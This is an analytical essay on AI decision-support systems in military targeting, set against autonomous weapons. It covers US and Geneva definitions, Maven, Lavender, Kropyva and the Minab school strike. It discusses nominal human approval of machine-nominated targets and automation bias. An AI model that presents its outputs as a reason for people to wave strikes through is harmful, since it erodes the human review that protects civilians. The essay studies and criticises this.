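In the autonomous case, a commander has released a loitering munition over a valley. This small aircraft circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. She has set the target type to "rocket launcher" and the time limit to two hours. Before the launch, she checked that nobody lived in the valley and judged the attack lawful. Forty minutes later, the lorry turns in from the main road, the model produces its label, and the munition dives. Blanchard and Bruun call this path to harm direct because a false identification leads to an attack unless something prevents it. The commander had to choose most of her protections beforehand, such as a smaller area, a shorter time or a narrower target type. Someone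 watching over a video link might also abort the attack, if the link works.

In the advisory case, the same label appears on an analyst's screen beside a picture of the lorry, and the lorry drives on. The analyst may notice that the tubes are open at both ends, or ask a drone crew for a second look. If she believes the label, she adds the lorry to a target list, another officer proposes a weapon, and a commander approves the strike. The output leads to harm indirectly, through the decisions of all these people, so the protections that matter are those that help people challenge, correct or ignore it.

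The law of armed conflict (international humanitarian law) requires both commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions before attacking. The commander with the munition has to consider whether the judgement she made at launch will still hold forty minutes later, while the commander with the target list has to decide how far he may rely on a score of 91 per cent when he makes his own judgement. Blanchard and Bruun think the second question has received little attention in the debate on autonomous weapons.

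Decision support gives people more chances to stop an error than an autonomous weapon does, but that doesn't make it less harmful, because the error can also spread further. The munition destroys one lorry and itself, while a false entry in a shared database can send three units looking for the same farmer, and each may take the others' interest as confirmation. Faster advice also lets a force carry out more attacks before better information about any one of them arrives.

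### The American definitions

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012. As the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported it, the original directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, replacing "a human operator" with "an operator".

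A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, can attack only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has chosen. A missile that steers itself towards a ship the crew has chosen is semi-autonomous. The directive's examples of target groups are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, a particular formation of tanks and a particular flotilla of vessels. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* takes the repeated "particular" to suggest that "any armored vehicle" would be too broad, but points out that the Pentagon has never explained how narrowly an operator must define a group.

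The article's test case is a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is doubtful that a person selected what they attack, because the operator chose a group that no longer exists. On the strictest reading, the drones became autonomous weapons in mid-flight, even though their software did not change.

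The directive's categories of autonomous weapon also include those that an operator supervises and can stop. The American definition therefore separates systems that need a person's approval before they act from systems that act unless a person vetoes the action. This is the same distinction as the one between advice and automatic control in a hospital.

The Pentagon's directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," Michael Horowitz, then the director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters (Breaking Defense, 2023). But an autonomous weapon generally has to pass two senior-level reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive either review "in cases of urgent military need" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

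On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to review and update the directive. Some Democrats in Congress fear that the administration wants to weaken safety procedures and the human role, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. In July, during the review, Just Security called for a modest update that would keep the definitions, explain target groups, and decide how to classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps.

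In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets, with a chapter on the future. Bloomberg's reporters saw the unpublished text, and their account, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes a passage about moving from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The human's role would change from approving actions to vetoing them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official's statement and the chapter can both be accurate, since the official described the present and the chapter describes what may come.

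### The Geneva negotiations and the word "identify"

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its member states set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which has worked for several years on a "rolling text" that its chair revises between sessions.

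The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes an autonomous weapon as a set of weapons and other components, or a single weapon with such components, that work together as one system. The system must be able to "identify, select, and engage" a target with no human operator intervening in those three tasks. A weapon fits this description even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets, and even if someone can use it without killing anyone. The states may still change the description later or exclude certain types of system.

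The word "identify" was contentious because, if a weapon must identify, select and engage targets alone to fall under the text, each verb gives governments another basis for claiming that a weapon is exempt. Suppose software in a command post labels six vehicles as rocket launchers, and a munition then picks one and attacks it. A government could argue that the munition selects and engages but doesn't identify. Removing "identify" would defeat that argument, but the text would then cover more weapons, perhaps even devices that merely react to a trigger, such as mines, which some people already class as autonomous weapons. The ICRC's long-standing definition mentions only selecting targets and applying force to them. Delegations fought over the word in September 2025, and France objected to a compromise that borrowed from the ICRC's language, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report,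 Vol. 13, No. 4*, the newsletter of a disarmament group that follows the talks. The word was still in the text three months later.

Many delegations thought the argument put too much weight on the definition. According to Reaching Critical Will, they wanted a broad description because falling under it would not make a weapon illegal. Other paragraphs would contain the prohibitions, and states worried about particular weapons could use the exclusion clause. This is sensible drafting, but governments would have to accept a label for their own weapons before they know what restrictions will follow.

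The description became paragraph 25 of the group's final report. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, was still circulating suggestions for it on 31 August 2026, the first day of the last session, according to the document list of UNODA, the UN disarmament office. Before the group adopted the paragraph, he read out the understanding on which it had proceeded. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, he stressed that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, and said, "What matters is what a system is capable of doing." The group had considered descriptions based on a system's purpose or its primary function but had not adopted them.

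He also said that a "specific group of targets" in the paragraph means a group that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a category, and it works out which objects in that category to attack, it still fits the description. Choosing "those four launchers" is therefore a human selection, while "rocket launchers" only gives the weapon a set of parameters. The result is close to the American rule on target groups, and presumably has the same problem with the scattered tanks.

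The states adopted the final report by consensus, as a later United Nations transcript confirms, but they reportedly dropped some provisions to reach it. Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post investigation, cites three people familiar with the closed meetings, who say the American and Russian delegations spent about fifteen hours of the final day getting these provisions removed. They included requirements that the systems be predictable and reliable, and a rule that a person must check military targets identified by AI before a strike. The account is second-hand and its sources are anonymous, but it fits the July draft, which did require predictability and reliability. The rule on checking targets came closest to decision support, because it concerned what a person does with a machine's identification.

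Paragraph 25 is not yet binding. Türkiye stated for the record that it considers the paragraph descriptive and the text's references to control and human judgement to create no new legal standards. In November 2026 the convention's Seventh Review Conference gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", Anews reported. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty at once, which 163 states had called for at the UN General Assembly the month before.

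### Patriot, fire control and the officer who always agrees

The American Patriot air-defence system detects incoming aircraft and missiles, and its software selects which ones to engage. In manual mode a crew member then decides whether to fire, while in "auto-fire" mode the system fires by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the same equipment can be decision support at one moment and an autonomous weapon the next, depending on its configuration, the rules of engagement and the orders of the day. They doubt that a fixed division between the two categories is very useful once a mission is under way.

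That answer classifies a system by how it is used, whereas the chair's understanding of paragraph 25 classifies it by what it is capable of doing. By the chair's standard, a Patriot is apparently an autonomous weapon even in manual mode, because it could fire alone as soon as someone changed the setting. The American definition also contains the word "can", yet Just Security reads it as covering weapons that are both able and authorised to act alone. The difference matters for the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The Altius can apparently carry out a whole attack by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to engage. Just Security therefore treats it as an autonomous weapon that its users run as a semi-autonomous one, whereas in Geneva it would more likely count as autonomous.

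Inspectors can examine what a system is capable of, and a commander's orders can't change that. But they can't tell from capability alone whether a person decided on the attack that took place, or who refused or could have refused it. The test of use is therefore better for judging decision support, as long as somebody records which mode was on.

Manual mode does not guarantee protection against a false identification either. In March 2003, a Patriot crew near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The error could cause harm only through the crew's decision to fire, but they had about a minute to make it.

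Recommendation software connected to a weapon is harder to classify. Blanchard and Bruun mention experimental programmes in which AI-DSS feed real-time fire-control systems, so that the software can cue a weapon automatically for its user. Cueing might mean only that a gun turns towards the proposed target. If the gun can't fire until a soldier pulls the trigger, the system is still in approval mode, though the gun is already loaded and aimed, and the soldier can fire it with one small movement.

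Whether a system can engage a target alone depends largely on what stands between cueing and firing. It can't if a person must close a mechanical switch by hand, but it probably can if the only barrier is a line in a settings file. The Geneva wording fits this case well because it describes a functionally integrated combination of weapons and components, so a developer can't avoid it by selling the targeting software and the gun as separate products. The wording does not fit a looser arrangement in which software sends a list of coordinates to an officer, who types them into another machine, because the integration then depends on a person.

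Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed and automation bias can turn AI-DSS into "de facto" autonomous weapons, with an operator who passively accepts whatever the system recommends. They say the Israeli system Gospel could become one because it reportedly moves quickly from recommendation to attack, while a person keeps the formal authority.

The phrase is useful as a warning, but it classifies the software poorly, because nothing happens until the officer acts. By the usual definition, that makes the software decision support. Neither the American nor the Geneva definition sets a minimum for the quality of a human intervention, so an officer who approves a strike after four seconds has still intervened. A record of constant approval doesn't prove much by itself, since the recommendations may have been good. The phrase would be justified if approval were nominal, meaning that the person giving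 it lacked the time, information, skill or authority to refuse. An investigator could ask what the officer saw, how long he had to decide, and what happened to the last officer who refused.

If a weapon that needs only nominal human approval is effectively autonomous, governments can easily evade any rule on autonomous weapons by adding an approval button. Classifying a system as autonomous whenever its operator hurries an approval would not solve this, because nobody could tell before an attack which rules applied to it. It seems better to keep the two categories as they are and write rules for the approval itself.

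### What the classification changes

In the American armed forces, Directive 3000.09 applies to a system only if it is classed as an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. It does not cover AI-DSS, as *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out. The directive therefore covers a missile that flies to a target an operator has selected but not the software that recommended the target, even though an error in either can send the missile to the wrong place.

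The memo's example shows how much can happen without the policy applying. An analyst asks a system for targets, and it returns a ranked list with sources, confidence levels and estimates of civilian harm. She picks one and asks for ways to attack it. When she learns that the target is about to move, she asks again, this time only for options that use weapons already in the area. The system's new option has a larger blast radius, so the officers have to weigh the risk that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians. People make every decision here, but they base those decisions on the list, options and estimates that the system produced.

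Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to such systems. A named individual in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement that involved AI-generated targets or recommendations. Operators would have to review every such target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle, and the systems would have to keep readable records of how they reached their outputs. Naming an individual is the easiest of these requirements to implement and also the easiest to abuse, since an officer without time to check a target is just someone to blame. The requirement therefore has to be paired with careful review, which would slow down systems that armed forces buy largely for their speed.

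The label also affects legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to examine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. An autonomous weapon clearly needs such a review. For AI-DSS, Blanchard and Bruun find the position unsettled. The ICRC's argument, which they report, is that software built into a weapon platform is a "means" of warfare and that software which influences how forces use their weapons is a "method". Rosen and Anderson-Samways likewise want mandatory reviews. (The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it reviews its weapons under its own rules.)

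The claim about "methods" is more doubtful. Maps, weather forecasts and staff manuals all influence how armies use weapons, but weather forecasts don't undergo legal review. A narrower criterion would be whether the software nominates targets or estimates civilian harm, because those outputs directly inform judgements that the law requires people to make. Reviewing this software would also be harder than reviewing a weapon. Lawyers can assess what a munition does when it is released over a town, but a target list has no effect until someone reads it, so they would also have to assess the readers' training, workload and time for each name.

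At the international level, the label determines where governments discuss a system. Blanchard and Bruun lay out three options:

- States could add AI-DSS to the existing talks on autonomous weapons. They would gain ten years of accumulated expertise on people and machines in targeting. But those talks are deliberately neutral about technology, so problems specific to AI might get lost, and the range of advisory systems could swamp the agenda.
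- They could set up a separate process, with room for human rights law and for lessons from medicine and policing. It would take time to agree on its subject, and it might produce rules that contradict those for autonomous weapons wherever the two kinds of system overlap.
- They could take no specific approach and rely on general discussions of military AI. This is flexible, but would probably yield principles too broad to tell anyone how to check a target.

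They think the evidence could justify any of the three and that the choice is political, though they ask states to consider whether a dedicated process is needed. The November mandate favours a mixture. Advisory software connected to a weapon already fits the description in paragraph 25, so the expert group can deal with it without new terms of reference. An intelligence database that produces a target list three weeks before a strike does not fit, and two years is too short for a group that works by consensus to also take on all military planning.

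### Anthropic's refusal and its critics

The same distinction was at issue in a contract dispute in early 2026. The Pentagon had adopted a policy requiring suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using them in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's response in February and March as unprecedented coercive actions against a prominent American technology company.

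"Any lawful use" leaves the limits to the law and the government's own policies. That is a respectable position, because elected governments, not suppliers, are responsible for how an army fights. But the main American policy on autonomous weapons is a directive that prohibits no particular weapon. A senior official can waive parts of it, and the president was about to have it rewritten. A company that wanted a firm limit therefore had little to rely on except its contract.

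Rosa Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, grants that the refusal may be ethically valuable, but criticises what it implies. Forbidding only fully autonomous use makes human authorisation look like the main safeguard, and lets targeting by recommendation continue. Under the law, a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection from attack only while doing so. Whoever decides that a person is a lawful target must therefore know what that person is doing at the time and in what circumstances. A targeting system selects and correlates data points to produce a finished profile, but the person who receives it has not seen the context needed to interpret the data. Approving the profile is therefore not a legal assessment, she argues. Villar believes that the human in the loop mainly helps to make such systems acceptable to the public.

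She makes an exception for tools that only present information and leave people to work out who may be a target. This exception weakens her general claim, because presenting information and nominating a target differ only in degree. An officer can make the assessment she describes if the nomination comes with the intercepts and images behind it and there is an afternoon to go through them, but not if it comes as a bare list. Her argument is sound against systems that leave out the context, or armies that allow no time to look at it, but it doesn't show that a machine's nomination always prevents judgement.

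Even where she is right, there are reasons to draw a limit at full autonomy. When an attack needs approval, a person can still refuse it. The limit is also fairly easy to check, because a system's construction and settings determine whether it can fire without a person. Inspecting the machine can't show whether an officer thought hard enough.

The most concrete reason the difference matters is that people and objects can change status between the planning of an attack and the attack itself. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carried soldiers temporarily, then returned to civilian use. It finds few realistic situations in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a serious risk of hitting civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender. The ICRC therefore wants states to ban autonomous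 weapons that target people and restrict the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A decision-support system's target list can also become outdated, but a person who has to approve the strike may look at the bus again and see civilians getting on.

Anthropic's limit does not cover the use that worries Villar. Claude is reportedly part of Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for the American military, which supports targeting but leaves people to approve each target. A rule for that use would have to specify how much time and information those people get and whether they are free to refuse. A supplier outside the command post can see very little of this.

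## What do these systems do in armed forces?

Armed forces use AI-DSS for tasks that range from scheduling repairs to proposing whom to kill. Nadibaidze and colleagues point out that even the routine tasks affect the fighting, since an army can attack only with the weapons and vehicles it has moved into place. The table lists eight common tasks with invented examples, starting with those furthest from the use of force. Damage assessment comes last because it follows an attack and may lead to another.

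| Task | Example of an output | Kind of output | Accepting it means | Rejecting it means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics and maintenance | "Replace this helicopter's gearbox within 20 flying hours" | Predictive and prescriptive | Ordering the part and grounding the helicopter | Flying on, or asking a mechanic to look first |
| Situational awareness | One map that merges radar, drone and satellite reports | Descriptive | Planning as if the map is right | Doubting a symbol and asking for another look |
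| Forecasting enemy movement | "70 per cent chance that the column crosses the river tonight" | Predictive | Moving troops to meet it | Preparing for other possibilities |
| Comparing courses of action | Three plans, ranked by expected losses | Predictive and prescriptive | Adopting the top plan | Choosing or changing another, or drafting a fourth |
| Estimating civilian harm | "Expected civilian deaths: 0 to 2" | Predictive | Using the figure to judge whether an attack is lawful | Sending a drone to count people, or waiting |
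| Matching weapons to targets | "Use a 250-pound bomb with a delayed fuse" | Prescriptive | Assigning the bomb to an aircraft | Choosing another weapon, or none |
| Nominating and ranking targets | "Building 14, probable command post, priority 3 of 60" | Descriptive and prescriptive | Passing the building on for approval, or ordering the strike | Removing it from the list, or asking for more intelligence |
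| Assessing damage | "Target destroyed, 85 per cent confidence" | Descriptive | Closing the file | Asking for new images before deciding |

Most public information is about the lower half of the table. Nadibaidze and colleagues surveyed the field in September 2024 and found few details about strategic uses, such as simulating how an enemy would respond to a plan.

The tasks also use one another's outputs. Suppose the map leaves out a school. The estimate of civilian harm for a strike next to it is then too low, the weapon-matching software may suggest a bigger bomb, and the target may move up the ranking because attacking it appears to put few civilians at risk. The officer who gives final approval can reject the strike, but nothing on his screen gives him a reason to, because the four outputs he sees support one another and all depend on the same omission.

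One click can also accept several outputs at once. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story by a group that monitors civilian casualties, follows an analyst watching a disused community centre. A phone enters the area and sends a text, and software translates part of it as "launching soon". The analyst doesn't speak the dialect, and the duty translator is away. The system matches the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo and gives him a risk score of seven out of ten, based on his posts, contacts, calls and movements. It classes anyone scoring seven or more as a member of the enemy force, and the analyst has three minutes to confirm or reject Christo's rating.

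The analyst skips some of the evidence and confirms the score, thereby also accepting the translation and the match between the phone and the man, though only the score was up for confirmation. Airwars made up the story, including the three minutes, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

This kind of scoring predates the current systems. Skynet, a program of the US National Security Agency, reportedly collected phone records from Pakistan's mobile network and scored people by how closely their travel and contacts resembled those of couriers for terrorist groups. Nadibaidze and colleagues write that the scores informed drone strikes, but were probably only one part of how the United States identified targets.

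### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because it had more drone video than people to watch it. By 2019 American drones in the Middle East had recorded more than 4 million hours, which would take one person over 450 years to watch without sleeping. Thousands of people labelled data for the project, and by the end of 2017 intelligence units were using its software against Islamic State. Google, the original contractor, didn't renew its contract after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest, and Palantir has reportedly since become the main contractor, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

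The Maven Smart System merges satellite images, drone video, infrared readings and location data into one view of the battlefield, with yellow boxes around possible targets and blue boxes around places that forces must not strike. This view is descriptive, but the same program can also turn a possible target into a recommended strike. In a demonstration that Newsmax describes, a Pentagon official started a targeting workflow from a detected threat, and the software weighed the available forces and gave the commander options.

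Maven now takes in more than 179 data feeds, according to Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). She says the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, among them Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 a day afterwards.

"Processing" a target could mean anything from drawing a box on a map to preparing a full file for a commander, so we can't tell from these figures how many strikes Maven recommends. We can use them to roughly estimate how much the reviewers' work can grow. If a person needs 20 minutes to check a target, 1,000 targets a day require about 42 people on eight-hour shifts, and 5,000 require about 208. An army that adds language models but no reviewers has to cut each check from 20 minutes to four.

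Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first, then came round to it and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, though he could see little of why the machine had flagged them. This is one unnamed soldier's experience, retold by a journalist. The targets may all have been sound, and his change of mind may have been reasonable if he had seen the software get many cases right. But a good record with tanks in open country is little evidence that the software will be right about a house in a town. Someone who can't see what a recommendation is based on will find it hard to notice when the software is dealing with a different kind of case.

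Officials describe the human role more favourably. Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that forces relied on Maven for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. She said Maven found possible targets, and that people double-checked its recommendations and made the decisions to strike. Frank Whitworth, who directed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency at the time, claimed that the agency's models match or exceed people at detecting, classifying and tracking objects. Even if he is right, recognising a building in a picture is a different task from knowing what people now use it for.

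### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The number of targets struck passed 1,000 within 24 hours and reached 13,000 after a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Newsmax cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that after three weeks American forces were hitting 300 to 500 targets a day.

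On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed that his forces were using several AI tools, which could do in seconds work that once took hours or days. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," he said. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven was performing.

Anonymous sources told the Washington Post that Maven suggested targets, supplied exact coordinates and ranked the targets by importance (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Two of them said that Maven and the language model Claude were together turning weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. The New York Times (2026) described a smaller role for Claude, reporting that it doesn't create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

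Many targets probably didn't come from Maven. American planners had drawn up targets for a possible war with Iran over decades, and the Israeli military said that the two countries had spent thousands of hours preparing their lists. The Defense Intelligence Agency also keeps a database of possible enemy sites, in which each entry has a number and an agency responsible for keeping it current. Every target must go through nomination, legal review and approval, usually by a three-star commander. Commanders had the power to reject targets long before Maven. Cooper's assurance is about who makes the decision and doesn't include a figure for how long that person spends on each target.

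According to the strike figures, after the first three weeks American forces were hitting at most 500 targets a day, a tenth of Maven's capacity of 5,000. If Maven was proposing close to 5,000 targets a day by then, most of its proposals were rejected. People may have rejected nine in ten, which would be reassuring. Or the software may have ranked the proposals and people approved them from the top down, in which case the ranking would have largely determined which ones were rejected. The published figures fit either explanation.

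### Gospel and Lavender

Israeli officials called the fighting in Gaza in May 2021 "the first AI war". Nadibaidze and colleagues note that the officials were referring to decision support, not weapons. Of the two best-known Israeli systems, Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender reportedly recommends people.

Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, has given the best account from a named source of how fast this work is. In an interview later that year about the military's AI-assisted targeting directorate, he said that analysts used to produce about 50 targets in Gaza a year, but that the new machine had produced 100 in a single day, and that forces attacked half of them.

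Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham for an investigation published by +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. According to them, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and at its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers spent about 20 seconds checking each name, mainly to confirm that the target was male, because the armed groups have no women. One officer said he added nothing except a stamp of approval. Another program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a suspect had entered his family's home.

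The officers also said that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* calls this a "10% false positive rate", a different and much worse figure. A false positive rate is the share of people who are not militants whom the system wrongly marks, and 10 per cent of Gaza's population of over two million would be more than 200,000 people. The officers' figure covers only the people Lavender had marked, so if the sample was typical, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong. The check also tested only whether a man belonged to an armed group, not whether it was lawful to bomb him at home with his family.

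Confirming that a target is male catches few such errors. It catches a woman whom the system marked by mistake, but not a man who shares a militant's nickname or now uses a militant's old phone. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour shifts.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account. They said they don't use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. They described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives whom forces may attack. According to the IDF, analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and in the military's own directives.

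Part of this dispute is about words, since software that cross-references sources can also produce a score. The more important disagreement is about whether analysts examined each target independently. The IDF cites its directives, which soldiers under pressure do not always follow, while the officers describe what they did. The system's logs might help settle the matter if they record how long each name stayed on screen and how many names officers rejected.

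### Griselda, Kropyva and the Ukrainian artillery

Kropyva, a Ukrainian artillery program, runs on Android tablets. A scout enters the coordinates of an enemy position, and the app sends them to the nearest battery and helps calculate how to aim the guns. The volunteer group Army SOS developed it in 2014. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite a report that 90 to 95 per cent of Ukrainian gunners use it.

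Suppose a scout reports a rocket launcher 9 kilometres east and 12 kilometres north of a gun. The distance is √(9² + 12²) = 15 kilometres, and the direction is about 37 degrees east of north. The crew also needs to allow for the type of shell, the wind and the difference in height between the gun and the launcher to work out how high to raise the barrel. When the crew fires, it accepts both a descriptive output (the coordinates) and a prescriptive one (the aiming instructions).

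Kropyva also works alongside Griselda, an AI-based system that processes intelligence from satellites, drones, social networks, news media and hacked enemy databases. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister at the time, wrote in October 2023 that information takes 28 seconds to reach its recipient after appearing in Griselda. Speed is valuable against moving targets because a vehicle travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers about 230 metres in 28 seconds, but 5 kilometres in ten minutes.

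A battery commander can use a second tablet or printed tables to check the aiming calculation, the step at which the software is least likely to be wrong. Checking whether the launcher is really there is harder, especially if the report began as a social media post, and he may need a drone overhead to do it.

Kropyva may not be an AI-DSS. Nadibaidze and colleagues found it uncertain whether Ukrainian artillery programs of this kind use AI or ordinary automation, and some experts call them traditional software. If Kropyva is traditional software, the AI is in Griselda, whose workings the gunner doesn't see.

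Much less is known about Russian systems. Bylina, which the Russian army uses for electronic warfare, reportedly detects enemy radars and radio signals, works out (possibly without an operator) how best to jam them, and passes the result to command. It is decision support only if the jamming waits for a commander's order; otherwise it is automatic control.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times. Iranian officials said at least 175 people died.

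No published inquiry has established what role, if any, AI played in the strike. The Pentagon's investigation began in March. In mid-October the Pentagon said it was still going on, although other officials said it had been nearly complete for months. In September a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime, but that finding doesn't show what the software did. The claims about AI come from unnamed officials, whose accounts changed over the year.

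In March, people who had been briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that the cause was an outdated record. The school stood on land that was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. A fence had separated it from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016, and satellite images showed a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still listed the building as a military target, and Central Command used that data to create the target coordinates. Investigators had looked into whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, but officials thought that new technology was an unlikely cause and that human error was more likely.

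In July, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials had bypassed them for "expediency" (summarised in The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). One source added that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the Minab site, but that its findings never reached the database. Chennamkulath (2026) also writes that some analysts had noticed the changes, but that the main targeting database did not include them (*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*).

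AI became a more prominent part of the explanation in September. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, reports that officials involved in the inquiry said some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on AI, expecting Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds, from the same investigation, that Maven helped staff do in minutes much of the target-list preparation that had taken hours in earlier conflicts. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that work to reduce civilian harm, and no member of those teams reviewed the Minab site. Palantir replied that other people are responsible for the data in the system and for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake.

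EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes to Bloomberg the stronger claim that Maven recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired American general who is not part of the inquiry, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Both claims could be true, because a person can make the final decision on a target that software recommended.

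The accounts from March and September can both be true, because the first explains where the error came from and the second explains why nobody caught it. A record that people had failed to update could have caused the error even if Central Command had used no AI, and reliance on Maven could still have removed a chance to correct it.

CNN's and Bloomberg's sources describe different failures. In one, staff bypassed alerts and so rejected useful advice from a machine. In the other, they waited for Maven to flag a problem and took the lack of a warning as a sign that the target was sound. Both may have happened, perhaps with different people or different software. The second failure is harder to prevent by giving people the power to reject advice, because without a warning they have nothing to accept or reject.

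### What happens to the time that software saves?

The evidence that these systems speed up targeting is fairly strong. Cooper, Kochavi and the systems' critics all agree that they do, though some of the figures are less reliable. For example, Republic World claims that 20 soldiers with Maven did work that had needed 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war, but this figure compares an exercise with a real war.

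It is much less clear whether faster targeting wins wars. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. Nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region.

Supporters also claim that software judges more consistently than tired or angry people. One of the Lavender officers told the Guardian that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief can distort judgement, but a consistent system also repeats its mistakes. If it wrongly treats a pattern of phone calls as suspicious, it will do so for everyone in Gaza who makes such calls. Analysts with different prejudices will at least disagree about some names, which can prompt a second look.

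The most consequential claim is that AI helps armies avoid harming civilians. It is plausible, because Maven can display no-strike zones and a program can compare far more satellite images than a person can. If CNN's source is right, a surveillance tool detected the changes at the Minab school. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with these functions told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. These reports of detected changes and anomalies come from unnamed people and only suggest what the software could do.

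Results from the field are less encouraging. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, examined the early American use of military AI in Somalia. It found that harm to civilians rose, and found no evidence that AI reduced it. The rise doesn't show that AI caused the harm, because the Trump administration also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Maven began, and that could explain much of the increase. But claims that the technology has protected civilians require evidence of reduced harm, which Somalia doesn't provide.

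Critics of faster approval mostly worry about whether targets are properly checked. Manson says the process behind commanders' decisions now moves so fast that they are becoming less able to verify targets. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, told the Washington Post that as the pressure to find more targets grows, there have to be checks that catch mistakes before they kill civilians. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation.

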